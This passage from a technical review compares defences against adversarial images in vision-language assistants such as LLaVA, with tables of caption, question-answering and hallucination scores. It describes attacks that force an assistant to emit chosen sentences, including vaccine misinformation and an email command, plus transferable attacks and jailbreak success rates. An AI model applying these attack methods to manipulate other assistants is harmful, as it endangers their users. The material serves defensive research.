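The robust assistants still lose much of their performance under attack. At 2/255, LLaVA with FARE-2 keeps 47% of its clean score, whereas the same encoder keeps 64% of its clean accuracy in zero-shot classification. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an assistant does give the attacker more targets. A caption has many words to disrupt, and the language model reads all the patch vectors, which FARE's loss protects only indirectly. At 4/255, even with FARE-4, LLaVA scores only about a third of what it scores with the original CLIP on clean images.

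The individual datasets show where the encoders differ:

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE-4, clean | TeCoA-4, clean | FARE-4, 4/255 | TeCoA-4, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 88.3 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 74.5% | 68.3% | 63.2% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 37.1% | 27.6% | 20.7% | 10.9% | 9.3% |

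Using a robust encoder lowers accuracy most on questions that require reading text in the image. On clean images, FARE-4 keeps 92% of CLIP's accuracy on VQAv2 but only 74% on TextVQA, and TeCoA-4 keeps 85% and 56%. Recognizing letters depends on fine detail, which robust encoders tend to lose.

Under attack, FARE-4 outperforms TeCoA-4 mainly on captioning. *Double Visual Defense*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the same pattern in an independent test. At an attack strength of 4/255, FARE-4 scored 52.8 on COCO and TeCoA-4 scored 41.1, but TeCoA-4 was slightly ahead on both VQAv2 and TextVQA. At 8/255, the COCO scores fell to 30.4 for FARE-4 and 25.0 for TeCoA-4.

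A larger language model does not make up for a weaker encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the encoders in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on clean images. Averaged over the four datasets, LLaVA scored 5.4 points lower with FARE-2 than with the original CLIP, and 15.0 points lower with TeCoA-2. These gaps are almost the same as in the smaller model.

Training LLaVA around the new encoder doesn't help much either, at least for FARE. In 2026, Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with a FARE-4 encoder for 336 × 336 images, and its average caption score on clean images was 13% lower than with CLIP. In the earlier test, swapping in the encoder without retraining lowered the score by 15%. Most of FARE-4's loss therefore seems to come from missing visual information rather than a mismatch with the language model. Retraining the connecting layer might recover more for TeCoA, whose drift is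 much larger.

Robustness scores depend heavily on the attack used. On 200 COCO images, Schlarmann and colleagues compared their staged attack with an older single attack, using OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 at a radius of 4/255. The model's caption score was 55.6 under the older attack and 21.7 under the staged one, which took about an eighth of the time. In the mild test that Hossain and Imteaj used for Sim-CLIP, OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scored 56.1 at the same radius, almost the same as under the older attack.

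### Forcing a chosen sentence

Schlarmann and colleagues tested attacks that force LLaVA to output an exact sentence. Their six target sentences included a link to a website, a false claim about vaccines, advice to sell stocks, and a command to an email program. An assistant with access to email could carry out the command, so one altered picture might make it send a message the attacker chose.

They tried each sentence on 25 images with 10,000 attack steps. The success rates were:

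| Radius | Original CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

This result is much better than the caption scores because forcing an exact sentence is harder than spoiling a description. But a failed attack can still make LLaVA give a wrong answer. *Double Visual Defense* repeated the test with ten images per sentence and 5,000 steps, and also scored the captions. At 4/255, no attack on FARE-4 succeeded, yet its captions scored only 80.4, down from 106.8 on clean images.

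The protection weakens at larger attack radii. *Double Visual Defense* reports that attacks at 16/255 succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE-4 and 26.7% with TeCoA-4. It suggests that TeCoA-4 resists better because LLaVA relies less on the image when using it, which would also explain the poorer captions.

In tests of FARE-4 at 8/255, *Double Visual Defense* reports that targeted attacks succeeded once in 60 attempts, while Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues used twice as many attack steps, and their 336 × 336 images gave the attacker 2.25 times as many values to change. Their untargeted attacks also did more damage, leaving a COCO score of 17.9, compared with 30.4 in *Double Visual Defense*. Higher resolution may therefore weaken the defence, although the two groups also trained and tested their models differently.

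### Attacks that transfer between assistants

Adversarial images that work against OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP also work against LLaVA, and Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks transfer in the other direction too. At 4/255, images made for LLaVA with the original CLIP cut OpenFlamingo's COCO caption score to 8.3 when it used the same encoder. When OpenFlamingo used FARE-2 instead, its score was 78.0 on these images and 79.1 on clean ones. The two assistants have different language models and connect them to CLIP differently, so the attack transfers because they share an encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call CLIP's plug-and-play use "a double-edged sword" for this reason. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that even a closed assistant is at risk if it uses the public encoder.

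A robust encoder could create the same problem if many assistants adopted it, because attackers could prepare their images on an assistant with that encoder instead of the original one. A later test suggests some risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, attacked OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and gave the images to LLaVA. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA's average caption score was 64.8, compared with 82.7 on clean images, while its accuracy on questions hardly fell, from 48.1% to 47.5%. The researchers don't state which encoder OpenFlamingo used. The drop in caption score would make sense if it was also FARE, since images made for the original CLIP did almost no damage to FARE in the earlier test.

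### Hallucination, science questions and jailbreaks

A robust encoder can also change how LLaVA behaves on ordinary images. POPE, a test of hallucination, asks whether a named object is present in a picture, such as "Is there a knife in the image?". Some of the absent objects are random, some are common in the dataset, and some often appear alongside what is in the picture. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). ScienceQA has science questions with an image and, in this test, a written explanation of the relevant concept. Schlarmann and colleagues used about 10,000 of them. With no attacks, LLaVA's scores were:

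| Encoder | POPE, F1 | ScienceQA, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 84.5 | 64.5% |
| FARE-2 | 80.8 | 63.4% |
| TeCoA-2 | 75.9 | 61.1% |
| FARE-4 | 76.3 | 62.3% |
| TeCoA-4 | 72.2 | 59.9% |

If half the objects asked about are present, an assistant that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, so TeCoA-4's 72.2 is poor. F1 falls when LLaVA misses objects that are there as well as when it hallucinates, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. In one example, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 answers "no" when asked about people in a picture that clearly shows many.

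Schlarmann and colleagues conclude from ScienceQA that FARE does not harm LLaVA's ability to reason. The small drops in score are consistent with this, but the written explanation gives LLaVA a lot of information besides the image. Testing LLaVA without the images would show how much the test depends on the encoder.

*Double Visual Defense* ran more tests on clean images, and robust encoders did worse on nearly all of them. The exception is VizWiz, a set of questions visually impaired people asked about photographs they took. LLaVA scored 55.4% on it with FARE-4 and 55.7% with TeCoA-4, compared with 54.1% with the original CLIP. VizWiz includes many blurred photographs and questions that can't be answered from the picture. An encoder that captures less detail may therefore do little harm, and may even make LLaVA more likely to respond that a question can't be answered.

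In the preliminary jailbreak test by Schlarmann and colleagues, robust encoders kept the attack success rate close to the rate with an unaltered image, except at the largest perturbation radius. But LLaVA complied with about a third of the harmful requests even without an attack, and replacing the encoder can't fix that because it doesn't change the language model.

### Dual adversarial fine-tuning

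The July 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, dual adversarial fine-tuning or DAFT, comes from the group that developed PMG-AFT. It combines FARE's loss with a loss on captions. For a clean image x and its attacked version z, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\left(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(c^-)) - \cos(\phi(z), \psi(c^+)) + a, \; 0\right) + \gamma \, \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where $c^+$ is the image's own caption and $c^-$ is the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The first term reaches zero once the image is closer to its own caption than to the wrong one by at least a, which is 0.2. The weight γ is 0.5. The attack raises the whole loss with ten PGD steps at 4/255, and training lowers it by changing only the vision encoder.

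QT-AFT added captions to FARE's loss in 2025, before DAFT, although Wang and colleagues call DAFT the first method to use descriptive captions for adversarial training. QT-AFT compares each image with every caption in the batch, while DAFT uses only the hardest wrong one. DAFT also trains on COCO's human-written captions, so it doesn't need a model to write them.

Wang and colleagues trained every method on COCO, put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and attacked 1,000 images per dataset. In the table, captions are averages over COCO and Flickr30k, and questions are averages over VQAv2, OKVQA, VizWiz and TextVQA:

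| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 42.5% | 25.9% | 20.9% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

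On attacked images, DAFT scores about two points higher than FARE in captioning and one point higher in question answering. On clean images, it scores lower than FARE by slightly smaller margins. The gains are similar in OpenFlamingo, and they are small but fairly consistent. At 2/255, DAFT is ahead of FARE in LLaVA on five of the six datasets and level on TextVQA. It also leads on Flickr30k and VizWiz, so the gain doesn't depend on testing with images like those it trained on.

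The comparison with TeCoA is less fair because TeCoA needs one correct class per image, and COCO pictures usually show several objects. FARE uses no labels, and it performed almost as well after training on COCO as after training on ImageNet, which has about ten times as many images. On the four datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used, FARE's averages were 64.9 on clean images and 25.9 at 4/255 after training on COCO, and 65.0 and 26.3 after training on ImageNet. The two groups used different test images, but FARE doesn't seem to need ImageNet to work well in LLaVA.

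The effect of the captions is harder to judge. Training with the caption term alone gave a captioning score of 30.1 at 2/255, well below FARE's 39.2. This is understandable, because that term uses cosines and so lets the embeddings change in length, as TeCoA does. Wang and colleagues also report a version that uses category labels instead of captions, which scored 26.3 on captioning and 25.9% on question answering. These figures and the classification figure are identical to PMG-AFT's, so the row is probably PMG-AFT itself. If so, it is a poor test of captions against labels, because PMG-AFT regularises probabilities rather than embeddings.

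In another control, Wang and colleagues used the least similar wrong caption instead of the most similar, and robust classification accuracy fell to 0.2%. They explain that the caption term is then too easy and soon stops improving the encoder. That would not explain the drop if the run included the FARE term, which gave 37.7% on its own. Either this run left out the FARE term or it failed for another reason.

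The two terms also differ greatly in size. The caption term can't exceed 2.2, whereas the squared distance for a FARE-4 encoder under attack averages about 82, or 41 after multiplying by γ. If DAFT uses raw embeddings, as the formula indicates, the FARE term dominates, which would explain why the two methods score so similarly. Changing γ removed most or all of DAFT's lead over FARE on captions. At 2/255, DAFT scored 39.4 with γ = 5 and 38.3 with γ = 0.1, compared with 39.2 for FARE.

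### Changing only the first layers

An encoder could also stay compatible with an assistant if most of its weights never changed. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers that make a FARE encoder robust by moving them one by one into an ordinary CLIP. On Caltech256 at 4/255, moving only the patch-embedding layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%. Adding the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little. On a flower dataset, moving the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

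In the FARE encoder, the patch-embedding layer had become less sensitive to fine patterns, and the first attention block gave nearly the same output for every image. Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both changes with all of CLIP's weights frozen. A filter slightly blurs the image, and a fixed array A, the anchor, replaces most of the first attention block's output h:

$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h$$

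The anchor can come from feeding a plain white image through CLIP or a robust encoder. The strongest version uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 and trains only the anchor, on 2,000 ImageNet images.

Nie and colleagues report higher clean and robust accuracy than FARE across 16 datasets, but their attacks look weak. In their test, FARE's accuracy fell only from 56.2% on clean images to 52.8% at 4/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE-4 on a similar group of datasets, its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.4%. One would expect the small drop in the first test if the attacked images had been made for the original CLIP. In that case, the finding about the first layers would apply mainly to attacks that transfer from CLIP.

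Nie and colleagues tested LLaVA on 300 COCO images with an attack at 16/255 that tries to make the assistant mistake one object for another. Under attack, captions named the right object for 21.3% of images without a defence, 38.7% with an anchor trained at 4/255 and 85.3% with one trained at 16/255. Clean accuracy stayed above 98%, but naming one object is much easier than writing a full caption or reading text. The test did not include FARE, so it doesn't show whether FARE or their method protects LLaVA better.

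### Encoders that are no longer CLIP's, or never were

Nearly all of these tests use LLaVA-1.5 or OpenFlamingo, which both date from 2023 and keep CLIP frozen. Many newer assistants train the vision encoder together with the language model, so the encoder's vectors move away from CLIP's and the language model learns to use the changed vectors. Swapping in a FARE encoder would bring back vectors close to the original CLIP's, which may no longer suit the language model. The assistant could then get worse on clean images, for the same reason that TeCoA harms LLaVA.

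Schlarmann and colleagues propose, but do not test, running FARE after the assistant's training has finished. The frozen copy in the loss would then be the assistant's own encoder instead of CLIP's, so the new encoder's outputs would stay close to those the language model was trained to use. The drawback is that each assistant would need its own FARE run, whereas many assistants can share a robust CLIP encoder.

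*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. It takes the vision encoder out of the robot model and trains it on images with adversarial patches, which alter a small area of the picture. Two loss terms, one for patched images and one for clean images, keep the encoder's embeddings close to those the original encoder gives the clean images. The trained encoder is then put back into the robot model, which is otherwise unchanged.

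The results of FARE and LORE on DINOv2 suggest that the same approach could work for an encoder that was never part of CLIP. TeCoA would be harder to adapt because it needs text embeddings that match the images. An encoder from outside CLIP may not have such embeddings, and training an encoder further inside an assistant can break the match.

FARE's loss relies on the class token, which may not suit an assistant's encoder. Some encoders have no class token, and in those that do, the assistant's training may have changed the patch vectors without updating the class token to match. Computing the loss on the vectors passed to the language model would be safer, although using all the tokens brought no improvement for CLIP.

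Evidence from newer assistants is scarce. Nie and colleagues applied R-Adapt to Qwen3-VL, whose vision encoder is not CLIP's, and report that it improved robustness too. Wang and colleagues expect DAFT to work with other encoders but leave testing this to future work. They also note that their method does not directly apply to closed models, since replacing an encoder requires access to its weights, which only the developer has.

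## Adversarial training with the language model attached

FARE trains the vision encoder on its own, but an attacker usually wants to change the assistant's text output. Adversarial training can use the same kind of attack if both the attack and the loss are computed through the whole assistant, including the language model.

### The loss on the next word

LLaVA's ordinary instruction tuning gives the assistant an image and a question and raises the probability of each word of the correct answer. Adversarial instruction tuning does the same with attacked images. In the notation of the previous section, with θ for the weights that training may change, the problem is

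$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; -\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid g(\phi(x+\delta)), \, q, \, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the correct caption is "a dog on grass". With invented probabilities, the loss on each word is:

| Next word | Probability, clean | Probability, attacked | Loss, clean | Loss, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
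| a | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 3.00 |
| on | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| grass | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 0.74 | 4.36 |

The attack mostly harms predictions of words that depend on the image, because the language model can predict "a" and "on" from the words around them.

FARE's loss penalises any movement of the class token, even if it doesn't affect an assistant's output. The loss above depends on all the patch vectors given to the language model, but only through their effect on the answer to the training question. It also needs images with questions and correct answers, whereas FARE needs only images.

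Although θ could include every weight in the assistant, researchers usually train the connecting layer and LoRA adapters in the language model, and either freeze the vision encoder or update it slowly.

Each attack step now requires a forward and backward pass through the language model. Freezing the language model's weights saves little of this compute, just as freezing the encoder's weights did. In LLaVA, by the earlier estimate, a step through both models takes more than 20 times as much compute as one through the encoder alone. The GPU must also hold the language model's weights and activations.

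The vision encoder's share of total parameters varies between assistants. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) lists four assistants in which it ranges from 1.6% to 18%. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it is 0.9%.

### Δ²LLaVA

*Double Visual Defense* introduced adversarial instruction tuning with Δ²LLaVA. Its vision encoder is ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues had already pretrained adversarially on web data. Δ²LLaVA-4 is trained against three-step PGD attacks at 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA-8 against five-step attacks at 8/255. Standard LLaVA training freezes the vision encoder, but Δ²LLaVA trains it at one-twentieth of the base learning rate.

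The right baseline is ΔLLaVA, which has the same encoder but ordinary instruction tuning. The table averages the scores over COCO, Flickr30k, VQAv2 and TextVQA, so it again mixes caption scores with percentages:

| Assistant | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| ΔLLaVA | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 47.6 |
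| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

Most of the lead over FARE-4 comes from the encoder, which is also larger than FARE-4's and takes larger images. Adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 raises the score under attack by about three points and lowers it on clean images by 1.5. Tuning at 8/255 raises the score at that radius by 5.4 points, but lowers it by 8.8 on clean images and slightly at 4/255. The largest single gain is on VQAv2 at 8/255, where Δ²LLaVA-8 answers 52.4% of questions correctly, compared with 41.1% for ΔLLaVA.

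The extra stage helps more against attacks that force the model to output an exact sentence. At 16/255, these attacks succeeded in 55.0% of attempts on ΔLLaVA, 20.0% on Δ²LLaVA-4 and 3.3% on Δ²LLaVA-8. Each model faced only 60 attempts, but the differences are large.

These gains may not all come from the attacked images. Unlike ΔLLaVA, Δ²LLaVA also trains its encoder during instruction tuning and uses LoRA, and Wang and colleagues report no run that changes only the images.

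Training Δ²LLaVA-8 took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or 1,150 GPU-hours. On paper, an A100 is nearly three times as fast as an A5000, so this would be about 400 A100-hours, six to nine times the earlier estimates for FARE. This total excludes ΔCLIP's pretraining, which took far more GPU time.

### The collapse from ordinary CLIP

Skipping the robust pretraining and starting from OpenAI's weights would save compute. Wang and colleagues tried this and report "a completely crashed model", but give no scores.

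Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured the damage. They attacked images with three PGD steps at 4/255 during instruction tuning and kept the vision encoder frozen. For comparison they used AdvXLCLIP-L, an adversarially pretrained encoder of the same size as CLIP's ViT-L/14. The COCO caption scores were:

| Encoder | Instruction tuning | Clean | 4/255, single attack | 8/255, staged attack |
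| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 121.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| Original CLIP | Adversarial | 77.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| FARE-4 | Ordinary | 108.7 | 67.2 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 120.3 | 102.3 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Adversarial | 112.8 | 102.5 | 56.2 |

With ordinary CLIP as the image encoder, adversarial tuning lowered the assistant's score on clean images by 44 points and made it less robust. Also attacking the images in LLaVA's first training stage, which trains only the connecting layer, helped very little. With the robust encoder, adversarial tuning improved robustness, but again only slightly.

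The evidence from Malik and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that a robust encoder is a strict prerequisite: it is needed when the encoder is frozen. TeCoA and FARE also start from ordinary CLIP, but they don't collapse, because they retrain the encoder. In the failed run the encoder couldn't change, so an attack still moved its output a long way, and the language model received vectors that described the wrong picture. The model could then lower its loss by relying less on the image and more on the question, which would hurt answers to clean images too. Neither group tested this explanation, and it may not cover the crash in *Double Visual Defense*, where the encoder may have been learning slowly.

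An intermediate, low-compute recipe would start from a FARE or TeCoA encoder, which takes a few days on one GPU, and then tune the assistant adversarially. Neither group reports this experiment. FARE-4 is much less robust than AdvXLCLIP-L, so it might not be a good enough starting point.

Malik and colleagues also tested two choices that affect how much compute such a run needs. Letting AdvXLCLIP-L's weights change during adversarial tuning lowered the average caption score under the staged attack from 43.5 to 35.1, so freezing the encoder takes less compute and works better, at least at the learning rate they used. With one, three and five attack steps, the average caption scores under the staged attack were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7, and the averages for questions were 27.3%, 30.2% and 29.8%. Single-step training did not collapse, which is consistent with Zhao and Bagchi's results with robust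 starting weights, and it needs about half the compute of three-step training.

### AdPO: preferring the clean answer

AdPO starts from ordinary CLIP and avoids the collapse. It uses a language model to compute the loss but not to generate the attack, and it updates only the vision encoder. Liu, Gui and colleagues released *AdPO* in April 2025 and presented a revised version at ICLR 2026.

The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use to make language models favour the answers that people prefer. For each image, training works as follows:

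1. Ten PGD steps attack the image exactly as in FARE.
2. The assistant describes the clean image x and the attacked image z. The first description, $y_w$, is the preferred answer, and the second, $y_l$, is the rejected one.
3. The program updates the encoder to make $y_w$ more likely for the clean image and $y_l$ less likely for the attacked one.

With π for the assistant in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy, the preference loss is

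$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid z)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. At the start the two copies agree, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good description by 2 and lowers that of the bad one by 8, the bracket equals 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

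Nothing in this loss rewards a correct description of the attacked image. Once the encoder is fairly robust, the two descriptions may be the same, and the loss then makes a correct description of the attacked image less likely. Liu and colleagues argue that identical descriptions cause no update, but that is true only when both belong to the same image.

A second term therefore rewards the clean description when the assistant sees the attacked image:

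$$L_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi(y_{w,t} \mid z, y_{w,<t})$$

The first version of AdPO used the plain log-probability. Liu and colleagues later added the weight sg(p_t), which training treats as a constant, because plain likelihood training tends to overfit. The weight makes the gradient on a word's score proportional to p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. A word that the attack has pushed down to 1% probability therefore gets a hundredth of the gradient it would otherwise get, so training concentrates on words that still have a reasonable probability.

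### What the small language model saves

AdPO trains with TinyLLaVA, which joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 to a language model with 450 million parameters. It then puts the trained encoder into LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose language model was not used in that training.

Counting a forward pass through the encoder as one unit, as before, AdPO takes roughly 40 units per image and FARE takes 24. AdPO also has to generate two descriptions word by word, which is slow. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, AdPO would take about 210 units, or about 670 if the ten attack steps also passed through the language model. Liu and colleagues rate AdPO's speed as "medium" and FARE's as "fast" but give no running times.

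### AdPO's results

The table gives LLaVA's averages over the same four datasets. All the fine-tuned encoders trained at 2/255. AdvSimplex, another method that trains CLIP without an assistant, has the highest average under attack among the older methods:

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| AdvSimplex | 71.8 | 35.3 | 21.9 |
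| AdPO, first version | 73.1 | 36.4 | 23.0 |
| AdPO, ICLR version | 75.1 | 46.0 | 32.7 |

The ICLR version loses only about a point on clean images and leads FARE by almost 13 points under attack, while the first version led by about three. On VQAv2 at 2/255, FARE scores 34.9%, the first version 34.1%, and the ICLR version 52.3%.

The scores for CLIP and FARE match those that Schlarmann and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. Liu and colleagues don't mention the single-precision stage or the targeted attacks on questions when describing their own attack. If AdPO did not face these, its reported lead is overstated.

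It is unclear from the ablation how much the weight in the second term contributes. The plain version scores 70.0% on clean images and 41.1% under attack, compared with 73.6% and 52.3% for the full method. But the plain version's scores are identical to the VQAv2 scores of the first version's encoder trained at 4/255, so the comparison seems to mix two training radii.

The same ablation includes "direct adversarial training", which scored 66.3% on clean images and 42.2% under attack. Liu and colleagues present this as a failure, but the model was more robust than FARE and did not come close to collapsing. They don't describe the run in detail, but if it also started from ordinary CLIP and updated the encoder, the result is further evidence that the collapse depends on which weights can change.

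Malik and colleagues ran the only independent test of AdPO. They found that it performed better than FARE-4 on clean and attacked images but was similarly limited under the staged attack. They cite the April 2025 version, so the larger gains reported in the ICLR version still need checking.

### Compared with swapping the encoder

Like FARE, AdPO produces an encoder that replaces the original one, so it avoids a separate training run for each task, which Wang and colleagues in the DAFT paper reject as too resource-intensive. AdPO's encoder also works in OpenFlamingo, even though that assistant has a different design. Under attack at 2/255, the first version of AdPO averaged 24.1 there and FARE averaged 19.7. AdPO also scored slightly higher on clean images. Oddly, the AdPO encoder trained at 4/255 was less robust in OpenFlamingo than the one trained at 2/255, even under attack at 4/255.

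Δ²LLaVA's gains are harder to reuse. Part of its robustness is in the connecting layer and the language model's adapters, which fit only one assistant, so changing the language model requires another adversarial training run. But its training covers many kinds of question at once, and other abilities declined only slightly at 4/255. On POPE, the hallucination test, Δ²LLaVA-4 scored 84.2 and ΔLLaVA scored 84.8. Δ²LLaVA-8 lost more, especially in reading text. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA was 38.9%, compared with 45.1% for ΔLLaVA.

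LLaVA scored 83.7 on POPE using AdPO's encoder, 80.8 using FARE's and 84.5 using the original CLIP. In a jailbreak test at 16/255, it complied with 8 of 40 harmful requests using AdPO, 16 using FARE and 25 using the original CLIP. When the image was unaltered, it complied with 8 using AdPO and 14 using the original CLIP, but with 40 requests that difference could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also applied AdPO to assistants whose encoders don't come from OpenAI's CLIP. These are averages over the same four datasets, at an attack radius they don't state:

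| Assistant | Original, clean | FARE, clean | AdPO, clean | FARE, attacked | AdPO, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92.6 | 82.9 | 92.6 | 38.1 | 53.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 92.2 | 80.8 | 92.3 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 22.6 | 40.2 |

FARE lowers each assistant's score on clean images by about ten points, while AdPO lowers it by almost nothing. If other groups can reproduce this, a loss that passes through a language model preserves what an assistant needs from its encoder much better than a loss on the class token. The extra compute would then be modest, because the attack can be computed on the encoder alone.

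## Billion-parameter models and robust pretraining from scratch

Most of the fine-tuned encoders described so far have at most 304 million parameters. Larger encoders raise the questions of whether a short fine-tuning run still works and whether fine-tuning can match adversarial pretraining, in which an encoder trains on attacked images from the start.

"Billion-parameter" can refer to the vision encoder or to the whole CLIP model, so here are both counts:

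| Model | Vision encoder | With text encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | about 150 million |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | about 430 million |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | about 990 million |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | about 1,370 million |

All later counts are for the vision encoder alone.

### From ViT-B to ViT-L

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255 on two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP, with ten attack steps and two epochs each time. The robust rows are for attacks at 4/255:

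| Test | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, clean, before fine-tuning | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, clean, after | 51.1% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet, robust, after | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| 13 other datasets, clean, before | 64.1% | 72.9% |
| 13 other datasets, clean, after | 48.6% | 61.1% |
| 13 other datasets, robust, after | 21.9% | 32.4% |

The larger encoder lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.1 for the smaller one, and 11.8 points on the other datasets, compared with 15.5. It also became much more robust. Patch size may explain some of this, because the ViT-L/14 divides an image into 256 patches and the ViT-B/32 into 49.

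Dong and colleagues found a much smaller gain in robustness. They fine-tuned on ImageNet at 1/255 with three attack steps, attacked at the same radius, and averaged over 15 datasets including ImageNet:

| Method | Clean, ViT-B | Clean, ViT-L | PGD-20, ViT-B | PGD-20, ViT-L | AutoAttack, ViT-B | AutoAttack, ViT-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 66.4% | 38.9% | 42.9% | 37.6% | 38.4% |
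| PMG-AFT | 57.4% | 67.1% | 39.7% | 43.6% | 38.1% | 38.9% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 67.7% | 37.9% | 43.2% | 37.2% | 39.6% |
| Their hierarchical method | 62.1% | 68.4% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 42.7% | 44.3% |

Clean accuracy rises by 6 to 14 points from ViT-B to ViT-L, partly because the larger model was better to begin with. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by at most 2.4 points. PGD-20 overstates robustness more for the larger encoders. For FARE, accuracy under PGD-20 is 0.8 points higher than under AutoAttack on the ViT-B and 3.6 points higher on the ViT-L.

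The two experiments differ in radius, attack steps and test sets, and any of these could explain why size helped robustness so much more in the first. In both, the larger fine-tuned encoder was more accurate on clean images and at least slightly more robust.

### FARE on ViT-H and ViT-g

Abad Rocamora and colleagues, whose main subject was the text encoder, also ran FARE on two larger vision encoders. These came from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on public web data. The training radius was 2/255, with ten attack steps. The table compares them on ImageNet with Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE-2:

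| Encoder | Attacked images seen in training | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked at 2/255, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.56 million | 76.4% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.28 million | 77.2% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 0.64 million | 77.8% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

Before fine-tuning, all three scored 0.0% under attack, so size alone gives no protection here. Size does help against cruder changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models against visible changes such as masks, blur and artistic renditions, none of which used the model's gradients. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a 13-point drop in attack success.

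Encouragingly, the ViT-H/14 lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy and was slightly more robust than the ViT-L/14 after training on half as many images. The two runs took roughly equal compute because the ViT-H/14 has about twice as many parameters.

The ViT-g/14 did worse than both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was fine-tuned with batches of 64 images instead of 128. It also processed half as many images as the ViT-H/14 over the same number of updates. Its original pretraining was shorter too, at 12 billion samples compared with 32 billion, according to the names of the released weights. The result shows that FARE can make a billion-parameter encoder fairly robust, but not how well the encoder would perform after a full training run.

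The clean loss looks worse on COCO image search. With robust vision and text encoders, the share of unaltered queries whose top result was correct fell by 0.4 points for the ViT-L/14, 1.8 for the ViT-H/14 and 4.7 for the ViT-g/14. The robust text encoders contributed to these losses.

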